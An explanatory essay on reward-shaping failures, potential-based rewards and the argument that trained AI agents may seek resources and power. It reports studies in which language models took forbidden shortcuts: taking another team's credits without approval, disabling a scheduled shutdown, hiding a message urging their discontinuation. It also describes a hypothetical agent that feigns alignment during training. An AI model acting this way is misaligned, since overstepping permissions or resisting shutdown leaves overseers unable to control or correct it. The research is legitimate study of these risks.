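An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns 99 in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, the best possible average. The worst is −1, which an agent gets by reaching the instrumental state and staying there.

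Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 5 instead of −1 in the instrumental state, to encourage the agent to reach it. An agent that keeps moving earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, but one that stays in the instrumental state earns 5 per step, so the agent should stay. Its true reward is then −1 per step, so a better learner gets a worse result.

A much smaller payment would also be enough. If the designer pays x, staying is better when

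x > (x + 100) / 102,

which is true for any x above about 0.99. A payment of 1 ruins the result, while a payment of 0.9 does no harm at all.

The threshold is this low because the agent can rarely collect the terminal reward. If half of its attempts to leave the common state succeeded, a full round would take four steps on average, and the intermediate reward would have to exceed 33 to make staying worthwhile.

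Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive to this kind of error. Some states must offer high reward but be ones the agent can't visit often, like the terminal state, where the agent can spend at most one step in 102 in the long run. Other states must have high value and be ones the agent can visit often, but offer reward well below average, like the instrumental state. They prove their result only for the three-state example and leave a more general theorem to later work.

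### Mixing reward with value

The designer's payment makes the reward for the instrumental state more like its value. Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward with value. If r is the true reward and V is the value of a state when the agent acts as well as possible, a proxy reward conflates the two to degree β if

proxy reward = (1 − β) × r + β × V,

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. The proxy can also differ from this mixture by a constant or a change of scale, neither of which affects what the agent should do.

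The example never ends, so the total future reward would be infinite. Marklund and colleagues therefore subtract the highest achievable average reward per step, 0.97, from each step's reward before summing. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental state has a value of 97.06 and the terminal state 99.03. These last two values are close because the states are only one step apart, although their true rewards are −1 and 100.

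The proxy reward at the instrumental state is then −1 + 98.06β. A proxy reward of 5 there corresponds to a β of about 0.06, and the agent prefers to stay once β is just over 0.02. A designer whose proxy is 98% true reward and 2% value is therefore close to the point where the agent does as badly as possible.

The theorem covers any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If the terminal reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough, an agent that maximizes the proxy will get a true average of −1. Small errors can still be harmless in some environments, as a β of 0.01 would be with the numbers used here. The proof's conditions are also stricter than necessary. For a β of 0.1, they require a terminal reward above 900, although 100 is enough in this example.

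Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a real proxy is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. But the harm doesn't depend on an exact mixture, since the designer who gave a reward of 5 changed the reward in only one state.

### Learning a reward from people's choices

Designers who learn a reward function from people's choices may accidentally reward a state that is bad in itself, which few would do deliberately. Marklund and colleagues imagine an assistant that sees a woman called Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, she might prefer a healthier kind of ice cream.

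In a common method from 2017, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. The programmers assume that a person adds up the reward in each clip and tends to choose the clip with the higher total. They then look for the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely.

But suppose the person also considers where each clip leaves the agent. Two clips start in the common state, and the agent stays there in one but reaches the instrumental state in the other. The person chooses the second because it leaves the agent one step from the terminal reward. The programmers' formula leaves out later reward, so it can fit this choice only if the instrumental state has a high reward of its own.

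Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, unlimited one-step comparisons that link all the states produce a learned reward equal to value plus a constant. In the example, the instrumental state would get a reward of 97.06 and the terminal state 99.03. An agent would receive 97.06 per step by staying in the instrumental state, but only 1.92 by moving on.

Real data couldn't establish a difference as large as 97, because people would choose the second clip practically every time. The agent would still get stuck, because the learned reward at the instrumental state only has to be about a hundredth of the learned reward at the terminal state, with both measured relative to the common state. With longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value, but even a small share of value can be enough to make the agent get stuck.

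Some evidence suggests that people judge behaviour by what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Ho and others in which people often gave feedback on how good an action was rather than on its immediate reward. Ho's group also showed that an agent treating this feedback as reward may stay in states that bring no reward.

### The agent on the ladder

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games using comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds and demonstrations by an expert player. In one game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent from this work that stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward function rewarded it for being near the key, and it could collect this reward for as long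 as it stayed.

The ladder is in one sense an example of conflating reward with value, as Marklund and colleagues present it, but people looking ahead probably didn't cause it. In most of the experiments, and apparently in this one, a program chose between the clips according to the game's score, without considering what might happen later.

Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecisely timed rewards. If a clip shows the agent reaching the top of the ladder and taking the key, the comparison doesn't show which moment earned the points, so the reward model may assign reward to both. In some runs, the experimenters also automatically ranked clips of the expert above clips of the agent's early attempts, which could make any place the expert passed through look rewarding. A reward model can therefore reward a means just because it usually comes right before the end.

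The games with human judges are better evidence that people reward means. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. The judges also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. Labelling mistakes also contributed to the poor results in Montezuma's Revenge.

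Agents persistently exploited the learned reward only when the experimenters stopped updating it and trained a new agent on the fixed version. The predicted reward then rose while the game score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, new comparisons corrected the errors.

This remedy suits a program that compares scores, because a clip of an agent standing on a ladder earns no points. It might not work with people who judge a clip by how good the agent's final position is. The top of the ladder is still a good position, so they might keep preferring it to most others.

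Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward function learned from transcripts of their sessions might give reward for each short period of resistance. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the AI therapist would get the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever. The company could correct this fault once it noticed, but the system might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

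### Paying only for progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. For each step, the agent receives the true reward plus

γΦ(next) − Φ(now),

where γ is the discount on later reward. The agent gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and has to give the gain back when it returns.

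Klassen's slides show how this stops a bicycle from circling. The bicycle moves along a row of four positions. Each move between them has a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, has a reward of 100. There is no discounting (γ = 1). With a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, the bicycle gains a net reward of 1 each time it goes forward and back. If the positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the bicycle still gains 3 when it moves forward, but it loses 3 when it moves back.

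| Payment scheme | Forward | Back | Whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra payment | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus of 3 for moving forward | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Potential-based payment | 2 | −4 | −2 |

With the bonus, the bicycle gains 1 on every loop, so enough loops earn more than reaching the goal. A potential-based reward removes this gain, so a loop lowers the total reward by exactly as much as it would without any extra reward.

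The factor γ makes the added rewards cancel when the agent returns to where it started, even though later reward counts for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a potential of 0 to 3 and back. The first step gives a reward of 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. The second gives 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3, which counts as −2.7 because it comes one step later, so the two cancel. If the designer rewarded the agent with Φ(next) − Φ(now) instead, it would gain 3 and then lose only 2.7 after discounting, so it could still gain reward by circling.

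On longer journeys, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel in the same way, so the total extra reward depends only on where the agent starts, where it ends and how long it takes.

The method also fixes the three-state example. Suppose the designer gives the common state a potential of 0 and the other two a potential of 5, again with no discount. The agent receives 5 when it reaches the instrumental state, nothing extra for staying there, and loses 5 when it returns to the common state. Staying therefore earns −1 per step, and moving on still earns 0.97. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues draw the same distinction between rewarding a robot for the level of the potential and rewarding it only for improvement.

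Klassen points out that the true value of each state would be an ideal potential. In the three-state example, each step along the best route would then give an expected immediate reward of 0.97, while staying in the instrumental state would give −1. The agent could choose correctly without looking ahead. If the designer instead gives the same values as a reward in each state, the agent stays in the instrumental state forever.

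Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based rewards have the same effect on learning as giving the agent suitable value estimates at the start. In the terms used for the animal experiments, a designer who uses these rewards gives the agent a cached value, whereas an ordinary reward for a means makes that means an end.

### What the remedy requires

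Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the reward, potential-based additions are the only changes to it that are safe in every environment. Other added rewards may be harmless in a particular environment, as the added reward of 0.9 was in the three-state example, but the designer has to know the environment well enough to check.

A poorly chosen potential doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can slow learning. If a dead end has a high potential, the agent starts out as if it had overestimated the dead end's value, and may need a lot of experience to correct the error.

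The designer must also give every possible ending of a task the same potential, normally 0. Suppose the bicycle in the undiscounted example can crash at any of the four positions, ending the ride. If it crashes at the last position and keeps the 9 it has gained in potential, the designer has in effect rewarded it for crashing near the goal.

A more serious limitation is that the designer must already have the true reward. If finishing the CoastRunners race brought no reward, replacing the points for targets with potential-based rewards for progress wouldn't make finishing worth more than not finishing, so the designer would have to add a reward for finishing.

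Reward models learned from choices have the same problem. They produce one number for each state, which doesn't show how much is reward and how much is value. A designer could safely use these numbers as a potential, but would still need the true reward, which the model was supposed to provide.

An alternative is to learn a reward that measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and others showing that such a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the measure is exact. But when Knox's group trained agents on learned approximations, the agents did poorly in several environments.

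Potential-based shaping also can't prevent the kind of error that occurred in Keys and Chests, where the reward was already correct.

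## From learned tokens to resource-seeking AI agents: the argument and its critics

The maze agent learned to collect too many keys from a correct reward, but keys are useful only in a maze. Money, computing power and access to accounts are useful for almost any task. Some alignment researchers therefore argue that an AI system trained on many real tasks could come to seek such resources much as the maze agent went after spare keys. The argument has four steps:

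1. Many tasks need resources, so getting resources regularly comes before reward.
2. A learner stores value for whatever regularly comes before reward.
3. It acts on this stored value without working out what a resource is for.
4. It therefore also gathers resources in tasks where they serve no purpose.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) defend a version of this argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Their rule of thumb is that training is more likely to produce a goal if pursuing that goal consistently went with reward. Most accidental links between a goal and reward should weaken as developers train a system on more kinds of task. For example, an agent that has played many games would learn that keys often do nothing. But a great many real tasks need resources, so the link between gaining resources and reward could survive even very varied training.

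Suppose a resource adds 1 to the reward in 90% of tasks and nothing in the rest, and getting it subtracts 0.05 every time. An agent that always gets it gains an average of 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 per task. An agent that gets it only when the task needs it gains 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The difference is only 0.005, so training would barely favour the selective agent. If the resource were a specialised tool that helped in only 2% of tasks, always getting it would lose an average of 0.03 per task, and training would soon discourage it.

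Developers can penalise an agent for taking what it doesn't need, but only if they notice. A penalty of 1 lowers the average for the agent that always gets the resource to 0.75, so the difference grows from 0.005 to 0.105.

### When reward can't tell a companion from a cause

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that training rewards whatever goes with success. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) first trained a language model to give two kinds of answer to certain prompts: good answers that mentioned AI and poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. In pairs with otherwise similar content, it preferred the version without the word "AI" 79% of the time, so it wasn't favoring the word itself.

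A reward model trained on these rankings still scored the version with the word higher in 77% of such pairs. Further training raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%.

Hahm and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with nine other traits, including asking for information or resources. This trait also became more common when they generated several answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This shows that the reward model had learned to give higher scores to requests for resources. But the procedure only selects among a model's answers and doesn't change the model, so it doesn't show that an agent trained on those scores would seek resources.

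The researchers also built in the link between trait and quality. When answers with and without the trait were about equally good, the trait didn't spread. So the experiment supports the step from correlation to reward, but it can't show how often ordinary training produces such a correlation for resources.

### Seeking resources because they help

An older argument predicts the same behaviour without any history of reward for resources. It holds that a capable agent with almost any final goal can work out that money, tools and its own survival would help, and will therefore pursue them. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, traces the argument to papers by Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. Ngo and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and add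 that an agent with such a small goal would need to survive only until it fetched the coffee.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the thesis a mathematical form. They defined the power of a state as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and a second door lets the agent choose among three others. If each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, the first door is worth 0.5 on average and the second is worth 0.75, because the agent can pick the best of three. The best of the four outcomes is behind the second door three times out of four, so most randomly chosen goals favour the door with more options.

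Turner and colleagues proved that optimal agents tend to move towards high-power states in a wide class of environments, and later work extended this to some agents that are less than optimal. But developers don't pick goals at random, and the proof doesn't show which goals their training produces. An agent that had learned to ask before taking anything might not move towards high-power states.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes it in a form strong enough to support the prediction that AI systems will disempower humanity. This criticism does not defeat the argument from learned value, which depends on how training works rather than on what a rational agent would conclude. But that argument has a similar gap, because showing that an agent habitually collects spare credits falls far short of showing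 that it would disempower anyone.

Experiments could tell the two kinds of resource-seeking apart.

| Situation | Agent that reasons about usefulness | Agent with a learned attraction |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar resource has no use in this task | Leaves it | Takes it |
| The task needs an unfamiliar resource | Gets it | Ignores it at first |

Fourie draws a related distinction between tendencies that follow from the goal people give a system and tendencies that arise by accident, when training, user requests and circumstances happen to combine. A learned attraction to resources doesn't fit neatly into either category. The agent's assigned task doesn't require spare credits, but if most tasks need credits, it's hardly an accident that training rewards getting them.

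The two can also combine. Ngo and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that choose actions by predicting whether they will lead to a favoured outcome. If resources had become the favoured outcome, such an agent would no longer work out what the resources are for, but it would still plan how to get them and might find methods that no one had rewarded. This would make it far more capable than the maze agent, which mostly headed for the next key in sight.

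### A shortcut for a limited brain

Rigoli suggests that animals treat means as ends because planning, though it works well, takes a lot of computation. With ten options at each of six steps, a planner has a million sequences to compare. If it knows a good halfway point, it can compare a thousand ways of getting there and then a thousand ways of going on. Money leads to good things in most situations, so a person can seek money and ignore the details of the situation. Computer scientists use subgoals in the same way, and Rigoli thinks hunting was probably at least as complex a problem as chess.

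This explains why a brain would store a value for money, but not why money would become an end, because a stored estimate saves just as much planning. On Rigoli's account, a cue first acquires a cached value, which then enters the reward function when the animal makes a decision. Only the first step saves planning. Rigoli considers the objection that cached values can't, by definition, belong to a reward function, and replies that this is too strict if we want to allow for learned reward functions. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that cached values can enter the reward function.

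The shortcut is also more useful to some AI systems than to others. A program that picks each move with a single pass through a small network can do little planning, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. A language model that writes out its reasoning can reason about what the credits are for, if it has learned to do so.

Steven Byrnes, who thinks of the brain as a learner that plans with a model of the world, offers an analogy that helps illustrate Rigoli's second part. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he compares such a learner to an agent with desires, together with a little demon that manipulates those desires and represents the learning process. If money had been useful for years and the demon responded by adding a desire for it, the agent would have this desire alongside its desire for food, and its planning might treat the two alike. But the demon can also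 remove the desire when money stops being useful.

Human psychology may be a poor guide to language models. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game where players chose which of six potions to learn to brew. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or did surprisingly badly. Potions aren't resources, so the study provides little direct evidence about money, but it does mean we can't assume a language model will come to love money just because some people do.

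### Would the value last?

Animals usually lose interest in a token once it stops leading to a reward. If an AI system keeps learning after its release, the value it has learned to place on useless resources should fade in the same way. Ngo and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that learning stops at release. In that case, the attraction could last as long as the system does, like the maze agent's attraction to keys.

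But a system can respond to new evidence without further training. A language model working on a long task normally has a record of what it has done so far, which can show that its last five transfers of credits achieved nothing. Having the evidence isn't enough, though, since the agent that followed a partner to the wrong spheres kept following even though it could observe its penalties.

Ngo and colleagues also describe how a goal could survive continued training. Suppose an agent wants resources, understands that it is in training, and plans far ahead. It could behave as its trainers want until training ends, so that training would do little to change its goal, and then pursue resources. A rat that has learned to value a tone could not protect that preference this way. The scenario requires the agent to value resources as an end, though. An agent that valued money only for what it buys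 would benefit from having its estimate of money's value corrected, so it would have no reason to resist.

It is equally uncertain whether the value would carry over to new situations. A rat that has stopped responding to a cue in one chamber may still respond in another, and Rigoli adds that the response can also return after some time. No one has established whether this also happens when an animal works to obtain the cue. If AI systems behaved similarly, a developer might train a system not to grab resources in conversations and find that it still grabbed them when running a server.

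Context could also limit the problem. A system might learn to request more computing time only when a job is running out of it. However, Rigoli conjectures that a cue becomes more valuable if it predicts good things in many contexts. Money would then be worth more to someone who shops in several town markets than to someone who shops in only one. If so, resources would be especially likely to gain a general value, but Rigoli describes the evidence as circumstantial.

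The biggest difference from the animal experiments is that language models learn from text before they receive any reward. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, note that this text contains the strategies people use to deceive others, build up resources and gain power, and that models may copy them. A model could therefore take money because people in its training text do. This is another reason to expect resource-seeking, but it also makes an example of it weak evidence for learned value.

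Older results that look relevant have this problem. Ngo and colleagues cite work by Perez and others in which larger models, and models with more training from human feedback, expressed a greater desire for things like resources. The increase with feedback training suggests that reward contributed, but the increase with model size could just reflect better imitation. Also, a model that expresses a desire for resources when asked might not try to get them.

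### A warning from ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers collected such moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. Then Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Terrace suggested that Nim had mostly learned that a flurry of signs for food or tickling brought the treat sooner.

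The chimpanzees with poker chips had prompted much the same dispute. Some writers thought the chips served as symbols, while Skinner trained a rat to do something similar. Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of AI repeat several of the old mistakes, such as relying on striking anecdotes and omitting control conditions. They say they want better methods because the risk is serious.

Their dessert example shows how much the story around a task can affect how people interpret a model's behavior. If researchers tell a model to recommend dessert A but also tell it that dessert B is better, it may waver between them. If they tell it both to finish a set of problems and to let itself be shut down, it may waver in the same way, and people will say that it resists shutdown. Studies of power-seeking often measure responses to conflicting instructions like these, or cheating at chess, rather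 than whether a model gathers resources it has no use for.

### Do language models take what they don't need?

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked directly for unneeded acquisition. Seven language models administered a simulated Linux system, with ten tasks per run and 2,800 tasks in all. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged whether the models had gone beyond what each task required, for instance by hoarding resources or collecting unnecessary data. It flagged 51 tasks (about 1.8%) as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of these. Environment modification was the most common category, and resource acquisition averaged 0.87%.

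Some of the remaining cases probably weren't power-seeking either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, about 5.6% after correction, but it often finished a task and started the next one on the list before anyone had assigned it, which Azarm and colleagues attribute to hallucination. Claude Opus 4.6 returned to tasks it had failed when its pass rate fell below the 70% it needed to avoid termination, and said so openly. That looks more like reasoning about a stated threat than an attraction to anything.

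To check the judge, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. But the model's average power-seeking score in the paper was 0.093 with these instructions and 0.06 without them. The judge may therefore be worse at telling instructed runs from uninstructed ones than the perfect detection rate suggests.

The low rates are evidence against a strong, general attraction to resources in these models. We can't infer from them what caused the few real cases, because the researchers didn't vary whether a resource was useful.

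Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, did vary this. Ten models worked on seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team was about to run out of cloud credits. The model could cut back services and ask for an extension, or it could take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts included using an account with more computing access and disabling a scheduled shutdown. Across all versions, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86.

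| Version of the tasks | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful, official route open | 4 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, useful, official route blocked | 37 |

The comparison between the two permitted versions is the closest this research comes to offering an animal a token that buys nothing. A model generally attracted to credits should have taken them even when they were useless, especially since no rule forbade it, but the models almost never did.

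The order of events also fits reasoning better than attraction to the credits themselves. The researchers reviewed the 86 cases and found evidence of a deliberate shortcut towards the task in 83. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first, but a model drawn to the credits themselves would have had no reason to wait. With the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short. It took them from another team and wrote that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

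These results don't rule out a weaker or narrower attraction. Only three of the seven tasks offered something like credits, tokens or computing access, and the useless version of those tasks was run only 90 times. If the models took useless resources 1% of the time, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing no cases in 90 runs. A model could also have a stored tendency to take credits only when it is short of them, in which case it would leave useless credits alone without having reasoned about them.

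In *Propensity Inference*, a much larger study with less clear-cut results, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) placed 23 models in 11 scenarios where they could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. The researchers varied 12 features independently over more than 600,000 samples. They called six of the features strategic, including whether anyone would review the model's actions, because these should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. The other six included general instructions, the date and irrelevant filler text.

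Strategic and non-strategic features explained the models' behaviour about equally well. Whether the action would achieve anything had only a small effect. We would expect this if the models were responding to familiar kinds of situation instead of calculating consequences, and it seems to conflict with the strong effect of usefulness in the office tasks. But Järviniemi and colleagues think their clues about whether an action would work may have been too subtle, and they don't know what the models believed. Most of the scenarios also had little to do with gathering resources.

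The researchers acknowledge that the division between strategic and non-strategic features is a matter of judgement. One of the most influential strategic features was whether the instructions gave the model a goal. A model that pursued this goal may have been reasoning strategically or just following instructions. Telling models not to act in ways people would disapprove of also had one of the largest effects.

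None of these experiments controlled how the models had come to value a resource, so none can show whether the models learned that value from reward or picked it up from text. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on varied tasks in which an invented token buys extra computing time, and another copy on the same tasks with a token that buys nothing. Both copies would then get new tasks with clear instructions that the token is useless. If the first copy took more tokens, the difference would have to come from its history of reward, because both copies would have read the same text and received the same instructions. Researchers could then continue training with useless tokens and see how long the difference lasted.
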